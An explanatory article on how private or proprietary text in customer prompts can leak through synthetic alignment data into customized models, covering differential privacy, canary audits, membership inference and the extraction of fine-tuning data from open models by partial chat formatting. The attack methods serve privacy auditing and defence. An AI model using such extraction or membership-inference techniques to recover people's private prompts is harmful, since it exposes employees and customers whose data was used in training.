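# Privacy leakage when customer prompts seed synthetic alignment data for customized models

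## How customer prompts become training data for a customized model

A customized model is a language model that a company has trained further, or fine-tuned, for one customer, sector or product. A bank may want an assistant that can answer its staff's questions, while a software firm may want a small, cheap model that does one job about as well as a large one. Companies fine-tune these models on alignment data, which consists of instructions, answers and judgements about which answers are better. This data trains the model to follow its users' intentions. Instructions that users have already typed tend to be the most useful, because public instruction collections don't resemble real use very closely. But users also type private information into assistants, such as details of their colleagues' illnesses and their employers' plans.

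Companies therefore train on synthetic instructions instead, or as well. A language model, the generator, takes real prompts, called seed prompts, and writes new ones that resemble them. The new text can still expose private information, even though no person typed it. Generative models can memorize their source text and output near-copies of it, and even a dataset without copies can support inferences about the people behind it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of private synthetic data, describes the belief that synthetic data is harmless as a common and dangerous misconception. How much private or proprietary content passes from seed prompt to synthetic instruction to customized model depends on where in the pipeline the real text is used and who handles it there.

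### One prompt, from the log to the deployed model

A hypothetical bank has 2,000 employees, who have sent 50,000 prompts to an internal assistant. In one prompt, a branch manager asks for help rearranging the rota because a named colleague is having chemotherapy. Six prompts, from 3 people, name a secret merger. Another 3,000, from 400 people, quote an internal price list. The bank now wants a smaller model suited to its staff's work, and its engineers decide to use the prompts to build it.

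The manager's prompt is already in a log, and anyone with read access to that log can read about the chemotherapy. AWS's *Prepare your training datasets for distillation* shows a sample log record from Amazon Bedrock, the language model service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The record holds the full prompt and answer, along with a timestamp, the account and the identity that made the call. A logged prompt can also hold more than its author typed, because many products add a system prompt and retrieved documents before the user's question. AWS's own example of such a prompt includes a passage about lawsuits from a company's filings. The bank's price list could get into 3,000 prompts this way without anyone copying it by hand.

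Next, somebody chooses the seeds. AWS lets customers label each call, such as with a project name or priority, and later filter the log by those labels. AWS accepts at most 15,000 prompts or prompt-response pairs per job. If the bank drew 15,000 of its 50,000 prompts at random, the illness prompt would have a 30% chance of selection. There would be about an 88% chance of selecting at least one of the six merger prompts, and about 900 price-list prompts would also be selected. The engineers who write the filter and spot-check its results see real text at this point.

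The generator then produces synthetic instructions from the seeds. If an outside firm hosts the generator, the seeds go to that firm.

Most training also needs answers or ratings of answers. Human annotators must read each instruction to write an answer or pick the better of two. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a privacy risk separate from memorization by the model. Protection added during training comes too late for text that an annotator has already read, so synthetic instructions reduce this risk only if they replace the real ones before annotation starts. A larger model can do the annotators' job, and Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to write the answers in their experiments. If a company did the same with confidential prompts, annotators would no longer read them, but the company would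 be sending them to another firm's servers.

The customized model is then fine-tuned. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on pairs of instructions and answers, and an optimizer adjusts its weights to make the given answers more probable. In preference training, people's choices between answers are used to train a reward model that scores new answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the customized model to produce answers that score highly. Either method can use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Yu and colleagues used LoRA to train 8.4 million weights on a model of 7 billion, or about 0.12%. The engineers who run the job can read everything in the training set.

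After deployment, everyone who can query the model can see its answers but not its training data. If the model has memorized a passage from that data, though, it can repeat the passage in an answer. These users' prompts also go into a log, and the next round of customization can start from those logged prompts.

### Four routes into the generator

What happens to the manager's prompt at the generation step varies a good deal between pipelines.

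The company can fine-tune the generator on the seed prompts, so that their text shapes its weights. Engineers can then sample as many new instructions as they like without going back to the log. Yu and colleagues sampled a million from each of their generators. No single synthetic instruction can be traced to a particular seed prompt, but if the weights have memorized the chemotherapy prompt, it could appear anywhere in the million.

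Showing the generator a few seed prompts as examples and asking for more of the same kind takes less work than fine-tuning it. The generator can then copy a name directly from its input, without having memorized it. But each synthetic instruction can be traced to a few known seeds, so a checker can compare it against those seeds to look for copied text.

Rewriting ties the output even more closely to the seed, because each output is an altered version of one person's text. Ideally, the new version keeps the task and changes the particulars. The manager's request might become a request to rearrange a rota around a long absence, but a less thorough rewrite might still mention a colleague's cancer treatment.

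The generator can also receive only counts instead of the prompts' text. It writes candidate instructions from general knowledge. A separate program converts each candidate and each real prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings near each other, and each real prompt counts as one vote for the nearest candidate. Candidates with many votes are kept, and the generator may write variations on them for another round of voting. This is roughly how Private Evolution works, a method that Yu and colleagues compare with their own. A vote reveals far less than a sentence, but it still reveals something. If the candidate about cancer and rotas gets exactly one vote, someone at the bank wrote a prompt like that. Designers of private versions therefore add random noise to the counts.

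Pipelines also combine routes. Yu and colleagues fine-tune a generator first and then use noisy counts to thin out what it produced.

### Services that do this for customers

AWS sells the whole sequence as a single job called Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation. Distillation means training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model. According to AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, the customer supplies prompts or gives access to its logs, the teacher answers, and the service fine-tunes the student on the results. AWS may also expand the dataset, to as many as 15,000 prompt-response pairs, by generating prompts similar to the customer's or by using a few of the customer's pairs as "golden examples" for the teacher to imitate. AWS calls these techniques proprietary, and a customer cannot tell from the documentation which of them is applied to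 its prompts or how much detail from those prompts the similar ones retain.

AWS says it adds the new prompts to the customer's own rather than replacing them, so the bank's real text would train the student directly, however careful the synthesis was. A customer can also choose to reuse logged prompt-response pairs, in which case AWS adds no synthetic data. AWS states that only the customer can access the finished model, and that it does not use the data to train other models for public use. This addresses the worry about a rival bank, but not the one about the manager's colleagues, who will all use the same assistant.

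InstructLab, an open-source project led by Red Hat and IBM, starts from examples that a person picks. In Red Hat's *Generating a custom LLM using RHEL AI*, the user prepares a file of question-and-answer pairs and a teacher model generates more like them, so a real prompt gets in only if someone copies it into the file. InstructLab (2025) later announced that it would split into separate components. Red Hat offers the generation component as SDG Hub, and the main use case in Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Generate synthetic data* builds training data from a firm's documents. That data could easily include a price list, but probably not an employee's illness.

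Microsoft's Foundry platform has a preview feature that builds a curated dataset by sampling real, recorded interactions of a customer's AI agent. The same job can also turn these interactions into fine-tuning data.

### How much sensitive text real prompts contain

The best available count of personal information in screened chat logs comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Its operators published 33,000 conversations after making, in their words, "our best efforts" to remove every conversation containing personal data. Yu and colleagues removed duplicates and very short instructions, which left 12,472 instructions, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo flag passages in six categories: full names, identifiers such as email addresses, places, organizations, job titles and dates.

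The model flagged more than 6,000 passages, and over a fifth of the instructions had at least one. Many were false alarms, such as a character from *The Great Gatsby* or an executive in a pasted news story, so the researchers checked 150 flagged passages in each category by hand. The share they judged truly sensitive ranged from 20.7% for full names to 41.3% for job titles. Applying the lowest share to all 6,000 would give about 1,240 sensitive passages, which fits their conclusion that the screened dataset still held at least a thousand.

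The estimate is based on samples and leaves out whatever GPT-3.5-Turbo missed. The confirmed cases include a grant application with the organization's name and the amount it requested, a business email for translation, and a medical report whose owner wanted the date of service and the provider's name. It is hard to say whether a bank's log would be better or worse. Staff may be more careful at work than visitors to a public website, but they also handle confidential documents there, and some of these, such as a price list, would not fall under any of the six categories.

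### What counts as a leak, and to whom

Statistical offices have dealt with a version of this problem for decades because they publish figures from confidential census and survey returns. Their methods, called statistical disclosure control, distinguish three kinds of disclosure. In identity disclosure, someone matches a record to a particular person, as when a reader of the synthetic data recognizes which branch manager must have asked about the rota. In attribute disclosure, someone learns a new fact about a particular person, such as that the colleague has cancer, even if the text doesn't name them. In inferential disclosure, general patterns in the data let someone guess a fact about a person with more confidence, even if that person contributed no data. For example, if the synthetic instructions show that staff at one office keep asking about redundancy terms, an outsider can draw a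 conclusion about an employee there who never used the assistant.

The merger and the price list fit this scheme a little awkwardly because they are facts about a firm rather than a person. The closest match is attribute disclosure, with the company in place of the person.

What an attacker can do depends on what they can get hold of.

| Attacker | Has access to | Can try |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Instructions that await answers or ratings | Reading them and recognizing someone |
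| Holder of the synthetic data | The whole synthetic dataset | Searching it for names, near-copies and odd details |
| User of the customized model | The model's answers | Typing the start of a suspected text to see whether the model completes it |
| Holder of the model's weights | The model itself | Measuring exactly how probable the model makes any text, without limit |
| Another customer | A model or dataset that the provider built partly from this customer's prompts | Any of the above that the shared product allows, from outside the firm |

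A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular text was in the source data. This is the least an attacker could want to learn, but if the text is a request to draft a merger announcement, a confident yes reveals the merger. Researchers also like membership inference as a measure of leakage because it is easier than reconstructing a prompt. Anyone who can reliably reconstruct a prompt from the synthetic data can usually also tell that it was in the source data, so a limit on membership inference also limits more ambitious attacks.

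Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true positive rate is the share of real source texts that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that the attacker wrongly calls members. An attacker who calls every text a member scores 100% on both without learning anything, so the true positive rate means little without the false positive rate.

Because testing with real secrets is awkward, testers plant invented records, called canaries, in the source data to see whether they leak. Yu and colleagues wrote six, each with a made-up phone number or address inside an ordinary request, such as a question about which US state a number belongs to. They inserted them once, ten times or a hundred times. Then they compared how well the trained model predicted each canary with how well it predicted thousands of texts with the same wording but different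 numbers or addresses, since a model that has not memorized the canary should not consistently predict it better than the others.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests of this kind find only the leaks that testers thought to look for. Differential privacy (DP) limits in advance what any attacker could find, even with attacks that haven't been invented yet. It is a property of a randomized procedure, such as one that trains a generator or outputs a synthetic dataset.

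Call the procedure M. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single unit: D contains the manager's prompt, say, and D′ is the same log without it. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, no outcome may become much more likely because the manager's prompt was in the log. Epsilon limits how much more likely it can become. When ε is near zero, the two probabilities must be almost equal, and each increase of about 0.7 doubles the permitted ratio. Delta is an extra allowance and must be very small. A procedure that picked one of the bank's 50,000 prompts at random and published it word for word would satisfy the definition with ε at zero and δ at about 1/50,000, but it would not protect the person whose prompt was published. Yu and colleagues set δ to 5 × 10⁻⁷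 for their 180,000 training prompts, which is less than a tenth of 1/180,000. Their guarantee covers a single prompt. Covering all of one person's or one customer's prompts at the same ε would be a much stronger guarantee.

The bound on membership inference follows in one step. Let S be the set of all outputs that would lead the attacker to say "member". If the prompt was in the log, the probability of landing in S is the attacker's true positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false positive rate. Put both into the definition:

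true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

This holds even for an attacker who knows every other prompt in the log and has unlimited computing power. Yu and colleagues report results at two main levels, ε = 2.91 and ε = 5.98. Suppose the attacker tolerates a false positive rate of 1%. At 2.91, e^ε is about 18, so the attacker can correctly identify at most about 18% of the members. At 5.98 it is about 395, the right-hand side comes to 395%, and the inequality excludes nothing. (The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, and that version still caps the true positive rate near 99.7%, which is not much comfort.)

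The weaker guarantee does begin to constrain an attacker who can tolerate very few false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is about 40%, and at 0.01% it is about 4%. All of these are worst-case ceilings, and an actual attack may fall well short of them.

Differential privacy (DP) does not prevent inferential disclosure. A pattern of redundancy questions at one office, for example, would show up with or without any single prompt, so DP allows it to be revealed. A company that wants synthetic data to reflect what its users ask about needs such patterns to be preserved.

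DP is convenient for synthetic data because of its post-processing property. Once a procedure with a DP guarantee has produced its output, any further computation on that output keeps the same guarantee, as long as it does not go back to the real prompts. This holds because an attacker could always run that computation themselves, and the guarantee already covers anything an attacker might do with the output. So if the bank creates its synthetic instructions with DP, annotators can read them and engineers can train ten different models on them by ordinary methods without weakening the guarantee.

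The condition about not going back to the log is easy to break by accident. An engineer who later deletes the synthetic instructions that look least like the log has consulted it again, and that step needs its own privacy accounting. If the bank adds real prompts to the training set, as the Bedrock workflow does by design, the guarantee does not cover them. It also does not cover the log itself, where anyone with permission can still read the manager's prompt in plain text.

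## Testing whether synthetic text reveals the prompts behind it

Even if the bank fine-tunes a generator on its employees' prompts, keeps it on a locked server and gives its engineers only the synthetic instructions, those instructions can still carry information about individual prompts. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted canaries in a generator's training data, then tried to work out from the synthetic text alone which ones they had planted. They did clearly better than guessing.

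A test like this, which uses only the synthetic text, is a data audit. In a model audit, the tester can query the generator and see the probability it assigns to any text. Meeus and colleagues ran both, so their results also show how much a company gains by keeping the generator private.

### The generators and the canaries

The researchers used two public collections of short, labelled texts. SST-2 has 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, each marked positive or negative, and AG News has 120,000 news articles under four topics. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on each collection separately using LoRA. Every training text followed a short prompt that stated its label, such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:". They then gave each fine-tuned model the same prompts and sampled one synthetic text for every real one.

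The synthetic text was good enough to use, which matters because a generator that wrote nonsense might leak very little but would be useless. A classifier trained on synthetic reviews labelled 91.5% of real reviews correctly, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews. For news, the figures were 90.0% and 94.4%.

Each test used 1,000 canaries. The researchers added about half of them, chosen at random, to the training data, repeating each one 12 times in the main comparison. Some canaries were ordinary reviews or articles that the researchers had held back. Others were 50-word texts that Mistral-7B wrote with its sampling adjusted to make the wording less predictable, as measured by perplexity. The main comparison used a perplexity of 250, which means roughly that each word was as hard to predict as a pick from 250 equally likely words.

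An attack gives each canary a score, which is higher the more the canary resembles a member of the training data. The usual measure of the attack's success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

### Two attacks that need only the synthetic text

For the first attack, the attacker counts how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic text. These counts make a very simple language model, called a 2-gram model, which predicts each word from the one before it:

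P(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + V)

V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. The added 1 prevents one unseen pair from making the probability of a whole text zero. The attacker multiplies these probabilities along the canary to get the probability of the whole canary.

In an invented example, the bank's merger partner is called Northgate, the synthetic instructions contain 1,000 different words, and the attacker wants to test the phrase "merger with Northgate". The word "merger" occurs 200 times and is followed by "with" 59 times, so the first probability is (59 + 1)/(200 + 1,000) = 0.05. The word "with" occurs 1,000 times and is followed by "Northgate" 3 times, so the second is (3 + 1)/(1,000 + 1,000) = 0.002. The phrase's score is the product, 0.0001. If "Northgate" never followed "with", the second probability would be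 1/2,000 and the score would be 0.000025, a quarter as much.

A raw probability is weak evidence because some phrases are common in any text. The attacker therefore trains reference generators on the same private data, with different canaries in each, and samples synthetic text from them too. Meeus and colleagues used four, and each canary was in the training data of two. The score is the canary's probability under the text being tested, divided by its average probability under the four reference texts. In the invented example, if two references give 0.0001 and two give 0.000025, the average is 0.0000625. The phrase scores 1.6 if the tested generator trained on it and 0.4 if it didn't. Real differences are much smaller for any one word pair, but a 50-word canary has 49 pairs and the differences multiply.

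In the second attack, the attacker compares the canary with every synthetic text, averages the similarity of the 25 most similar ones, and divides the result by the same average from the reference generators. Meeus and colleagues tried two measures of similarity, word overlap and the closeness of the texts' embeddings. The second should catch a paraphrase.

### Data access compared with model access

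The AUCs for canaries with ordinary labels were as follows.

| Collection | Canaries | Model audit | Data audit: word pairs | Data audit: shared words | Data audit: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| SST-2 | Odd texts | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| AG News | Ordinary articles | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| AG News | Odd texts | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

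The word-pair attack beat both similarity attacks in every row, even though it is cruder than an embedding. A canary seems to influence many small word choices across the synthetic text, but this rarely produces a text that resembles the canary as a whole. Counting runs of three or four words instead of two weakened the attack, presumably because few of a canary's longer runs appear anywhere in the output.

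An AUC of 0.74 averages over easy and hard cases, and an attacker who wants to act on a result may need more certainty. At a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1% of canaries, the word-pair attack found 10.4% of the ordinary review canaries and 5.0% of the ordinary article canaries. At the same rate, the model audit found 14.8% of the review canaries and 94.1% of the article canaries. Keeping the generator private therefore made surprisingly little difference to a cautious attacker for short, ordinary reviews, but a very large difference for news articles.

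Meeus and colleagues measured the gap by varying how many copies of each canary went into the training data. On SST-2, a canary with 16 copies was about as exposed through the synthetic text as one with 2 copies was through the model, or one with a single copy at low false positive rates. AG News gave similar results. A canary therefore needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be equally exposed through the synthetic text.

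That protects the bank's secrets, but not all of them equally. If repetition has the same effect in a prompt log as it did here, the price list, which appears in 3,000 prompts, is more likely to show up in the synthetic text than the single chemotherapy prompt, even if attackers can't access the generator.

### Why odd text stays in the model

Testers have usually made canaries as unpredictable as possible, because a model can predict such text only by memorizing it. This works for model audits, whose AUC kept rising as Meeus and colleagues raised the perplexity of their canaries. But the AUC of the data audit rose at first, then fell, and ended near 0.5 for canaries about as unpredictable as a random string.

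Ordinary sampling almost never produces a memorized string of nonsense because the generator picks each word based on the words before it. The string becomes probable only after its own first few words, and a generator asked for a film review is very unlikely to start with those. The string is still in the weights, so an attacker with access to the model can test for it directly.

This suggested a better canary, with an ordinary opening that the generator might well produce by itself and an unusual ending that it has to memorize. The researchers built such canaries with an overall perplexity of about 31 and inserted each one 16 times. On SST-2, the word-pair attack had an AUC of 0.673 for canaries with no ordinary opening, 0.760 for those with a 30-word ordinary opening and 0.741 for wholly ordinary reviews. On AG News, the highest AUC was 0.716, with a 20-word opening, compared with 0.692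 with no ordinary opening and 0.676 for wholly ordinary articles.

With about 500 members and 500 non-members, an AUC in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.015. The mixed canaries' improvement over wholly odd text on SST-2 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but their small lead over ordinary reviews could be. The AG News pattern is less reliable, since a 10-word opening did worse there than no opening. The mixed canaries were also not the easiest to identify at a false positive rate of 1% on either dataset. Still, the mechanism is plausible. It is worrying for prompts because many confidential ones open with a stock request, such as one to polish an email, followed by details that occur nowhere else.

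A model audit is a poor guide to which records leak through the synthetic data. For the same odd canaries, scores from the two audits correlated at only 0.20 on SST-2 and 0.23 on AG News. Some canaries that scored very low in the model audit scored high in the data audit.

### Why searching for copied strings misses the leak

Searching a synthetic dataset for long passages from the real one can miss leakage that an attack can detect. Meeus and colleagues measured how much of their 50-word mixed canaries on SST-2 reappeared in the synthetic text. On average, 4.9 of a canary's 47 four-word sequences appeared somewhere in that text when the canary was in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it wasn't. For eight-word sequences, the average was about 0.1 in both cases. The word-pair attack on these canaries still had an AUC of 0.760.

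The canary that the attack identified most confidently began as a review of a romantic comedy and ended with the website boilerplate "Embed from Getty Images", repeated twice. The boilerplate appeared in the synthetic text, but the longest copied stretch was 52 of the canary's 296 characters. Two of the reference generators had also trained on this canary 16 times, and their output showed hardly any trace of it. Whether a training text leaves traces in the output seems to depend partly on chance in training and sampling, so finding none in one batch of synthetic text doesn't rule out leakage in the next batch from a retrained generator.

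Synthetic text can reproduce training data verbatim when that data is repeated often enough. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), the researchers put five canaries with invented personal details into the training data 100 times each. Without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic clinical notes. A string search is worth running to catch such copying, but an empty result doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

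A search can also produce false positives. One of Meeus and colleagues' canaries mentioned the film *The Sum of All Fears*, and the title appeared in synthetic text from generators that had never trained on that canary. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how common such coincidences are, using real records instead of canaries. They assigned each record by coin flip to either the generator's training data or a held-out group, then searched the synthetic text for personal details that appeared in only one record across both groups. A match with a held-out record, which they call a phantom disclosure, must have some cause other than training on that record, such as the generator writing phone numbers in the usual format.

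For a collection of financial documents with fictitious personal details, a fine-tuned generator produced 492 matches with training records and 271 with held-out records. Since the two groups were about equal in size, coincidence probably explains about 271 of the training matches too, leaving roughly 220 that need the training data to explain them. Counting all 492 as leaks would more than double the estimate, while dismissing them all because a few were obvious coincidences would miss a real leak.

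Amin and colleagues also audited synthetic text from a model that rewrote each record under instructions to leave out personal details and avoid copying sentences. Among the records least like any others, an embedding attack reached an AUC of 0.93 on New York Times reader comments and 0.86 on tweets. One rewrite of a comment about Colombian football clubs and drug money changed the wording but kept the clubs, the family name and the complaint. These results reverse the ranking that Meeus and colleagues found, probably because the records entered the generator by a different route. A rewrite keeps the meaning of a single source text, so the source can be identified from its nearest neighbour, whereas a fine-tuned generator spreads each record's influence over everything it writes. A tester who doesn't know which route a supplier used would have to try both attacks.

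### From film reviews to a prompt log

None of these experiments used chat prompts. SST-2 and AG News are collections of short texts on a narrow range of subjects, and the experiments used each text's label to specify what the generator should write. A log of employees' prompts is more varied and has no such labels, and one prompt may contain several pages of a pasted document. It isn't obvious whether these differences would make a single prompt harder to detect, because the log contains so many kinds of text, or easier, because fewer other prompts resemble it.

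The canaries were also unusually exposed. In the main comparison, the training data included about 500 canaries, each repeated 12 times, for a total of about 6,000 records. The attacker knew the rest of the private data, the training procedure, the prompts and the sampling settings, and had the computing power to fine-tune four more generators. Few outsiders have that knowledge and computing power, but the company's own testers do, so it makes sense for them to assume a well-informed attacker.

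Some conditions in practice could make leakage worse. The word-pair attack grew stronger when Meeus and colleagues sampled more synthetic text from the same generator. They normally sampled one text per real record, whereas Yu and colleagues sampled a million instructions from each generator, more than five per training prompt.

Later results with the same attack have been mixed. Amin and colleagues tried it on text from a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and got AUCs of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.56 on three collections. Only the last was distinguishable from guessing. Their own attack, which looks for rare strings from real records, reached 0.63 on the financial documents and 0.53 or less on the other two. The earlier figure of 0.74 therefore may not carry over to another pipeline. A score near 0.5 also doesn't show that the text is safe, because a stronger attack might still find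 leakage. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents a far stronger data audit, although it too falls well short of a model audit.

### When the seeds are examples in a prompt

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) popularized the use of seed prompts as examples for the generator. Each request to the generator included eight example instructions, six written by people and two generated earlier. New instructions were added to the pool of examples, and the process generated about 52,000 in total. The human-written examples came from a set of 175 that the researchers and their labmates wrote for the project, so there was no private information to leak.

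There is very little evidence on how much private content such a generator copies from its examples. Researchers have usually measured overlap to check that the output was varied. Wang and colleagues compared each new instruction with its most similar seed using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They report that a decent number of instructions had little overlap with any seed. *REFINE-AF* (2025) found much the same with three smaller generators and 175 seeds, as did *SeRL* (2025) with mathematics problems.

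A low overlap score is not evidence of privacy. Wang and colleagues' filter rejected a new instruction if its ROUGE-L with any existing one was 0.7 or more. Suppose the branch manager's seed prompt reads "Help me rearrange Friday's rota because Dana Whitlock is having chemotherapy", and the generator writes "Write a kind card from the branch team to Dana Whitlock, who is having chemotherapy". The texts have 11 and 15 words and share five in the same order ("Dana Whitlock is having chemotherapy"), so their ROUGE-L is 2 × 5 / (11 + 15), or about 0.38. The filter would keep the new instruction, and it would appear reasonably original on a chart of overlap scores.

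The method's small seed pool and its reuse of synthetic instructions as examples could both make copying worse. With 175 human-written examples and six drawn at each step, each one appears about once every 29 steps, which gives the generator many chances to copy the same secret. If the bank used 15,000 seeds, each would appear about once every 2,500 steps. Because synthetic instructions can later serve as examples, a name that gets into one can spread to instructions whose own human-written examples never contained it. A checker who compares each output only with the real seeds shown at that step would miss these copies.

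More suitable measurements exist in principle. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) defines entity leakage percentage as the share of private names and other identifying terms in the examples that reappear in the output. If the examples contain 20 such terms and the output repeats three, the leakage is 15%. A paraphrase could still reveal the merger without raising this percentage. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes a canary test for systems that answer questions using private examples. The tester flips a coin to decide whether to add a canary to the examples, asks a question designed to draw it out, and guesses from the answer whether it was there. The tester repeats this many times. Someone who has only the finished dataset can't ask such a question, so the result doesn't directly measure the risk for synthetic instructions.

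Amin and colleagues' comparison with held-out records requires no questions and no assumptions about how the generator used its source text. The bank could split its seed prompts by coin flip, give the generator only one half, and count how many rare details from each half appear in the synthetic instructions.

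## Testing whether the leak reaches the customized model

Most of the bank's employees will use the customized model but never open the synthetic dataset. The merger can leak to them only if training on the synthetic instructions encodes it in the model's weights and the model then reveals it in an answer.

In principle, fine-tuning on the synthetic text can't leak more about the seed prompts than the text itself does, for the same reason that post-processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee. This holds only if the synthetic text is the model's only link to the seed prompts, so it fails if the company also adds real prompts to the training set or if the base model was already trained on them.

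*SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private synthetic text, found that on one dataset, PSYTAR, membership inference worked better against a classifier trained on differentially private synthetic text than against one trained with differential privacy on the real text, at the same epsilon. This odd result may be explained by overlap between PSYTAR and the generator's original training data, which the privacy guarantee did not cover. The benchmark's estimates suggest that this overlap was greater for PSYTAR than for most of the other datasets.

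### Whose data leaked after training on generated text

In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) found that models leaked more personal data after fine-tuning on generated text than before. However, neither of their two main experiments shows that private seeds leaked through the synthetic data.

The first test used public emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers gave Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the openings of 2,220 emails, and it generated a continuation for each. They fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results, using a memory-saving version of LoRA. They then gave each model five people's names and email addresses, followed by a sixth name, and checked whether it produced the sixth person's address. They did this for 1,000 rows of the email dataset.

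| Model | Addresses extracted before fine-tuning | Addresses extracted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 36 | 52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 41 | 53 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 48 | 58 |

These are worst cases, since the researchers searched for the learning rate and question format that extracted the most addresses.

A model could have produced a correct address in three ways. It might have recalled the address, because all the Pythia models had trained on the Enron emails before the experiment began. It might have learned the address from the generated text, because the 1,000 test rows were among the 2,220 that supplied the seeds. Or it might have guessed. The generated emails contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, which gave the model many examples of how a company forms an address from a name, and the scoring accepted near misses. In the researchers' example, the model answers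 "jdoe@wellenergy.com" when the true address is "jdoe13@wellenergy.com".

Akkus and colleagues repeated the test with invented names and addresses, and with OPT, a model family whose training data contained no Enron emails. The number of extractions mostly stayed level or rose, with increases of about 40% for some question formats. Earlier training can't explain those increases, but guessing could, because an invented address such as "kevin.collins@example.com" follows directly from the name.

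Their second experiment resembles the bank's pipeline more closely. The researchers wrote 64 legal tasks with 75 worked examples, taking the inputs from a collection of US court opinions called FreeLaw. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 4,000 new instructions from these seeds. The researchers then fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on the new instructions and ran four membership inference attacks. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.53 before fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing, and the highest ones afterwards were between 0.73 and 0.87.

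However, the "members" in this test were 100 opinions from the part of FreeLaw on which Pythia had originally trained, not the seeds. The seeds came from the held-out part, which also supplied the 100 non-members. Memorizing seeds would, if anything, have made the non-members look more like members and lowered the score. The experiment therefore measured leakage of the model's earlier training data rather than of the seeds. Even for that data, the comparison between the base and fine-tuned models is not exact, because the researchers put the opinions into an instruction format for the fine-tuned model but used plain text for the base model.

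A better-controlled experiment supports this narrower reading. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used pairs of names and email addresses. They trained a model on the pairs and then on unrelated text, and it could then produce fewer of the addresses. Further fine-tuning on model-written examples raised the share it could produce from 42% to 63%. Adding the same fine-tuned weights to a matching model that had never trained on the pairs gave no improvement. The effect was much weaker when names and answers were paired at random, so an address built from a name is probably easier to recover than an account number.

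Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) counted passages from the original training data that a model could still repeat word for word after fine-tuning. Most methods hardly changed the count, and one reduced it slightly. The fine-tuning data may explain why the results differ. Akkus and colleagues' generated emails were full of the same kind of name-and-address pairs that they later tested, whereas Marek and colleagues fine-tuned on books and chat dialogues and looked for exact passages.

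The bank's risk depends largely on the base model. If it is a public model, any earlier training data that resurfaces probably belongs to somebody else. But if the bank builds next year's assistant on top of this year's, training on even a clean new dataset could make some of what this year's model learned from employees' prompts easier to extract.

### Getting the training instructions back out

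An attacker who can't obtain the synthetic dataset may be able to reconstruct part of it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also published its training data, including 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with only some of the formatting that models learn during supervised fine-tuning. It tended to produce a user's request followed by an answer. They collected a million such texts and searched the real training data for the closest match to each.

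Barbero and colleagues found that the measured amount of memorization depended heavily on how they compared the model's output with its training data. With character-level comparison and a threshold of 0.9, almost nothing counted as memorized. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same equation, working and answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.70 on character comparison and 0.99 on embedding comparison. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the training data that can be extracted.

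Embedding scores have the opposite weakness, because a training set with thousands of similar arithmetic questions will contain a close match for almost any new one, whether or not the model memorized that match. Comparing against held-out records, as Amin and colleagues did for synthetic text, would show how many close matches arise by coincidence.

Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples. On six of eight benchmarks, the new model beat a model trained on the original data or came within a percentage point of it. It did worse on competition mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and much worse on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). This shows that a competitor could copy much of the value of a carefully built dataset. The result is weaker evidence of memorization, because training on a good model's output often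 works well even when that output is new.

The researchers also extracted data from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model reproduced some training questions word for word, and the probability of some others rose about a millionfold during training, from around 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This was more surprising than leakage after supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, and there is no obvious reason why that would make the questions more probable. A company therefore can't assume that prompts are safe because it used them only for reinforcement learning.

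This applies to models whose weights the attacker holds. A hosted service normally adds the formatting itself, so its users can't leave out the question in the same way. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might get around this but didn't try it.

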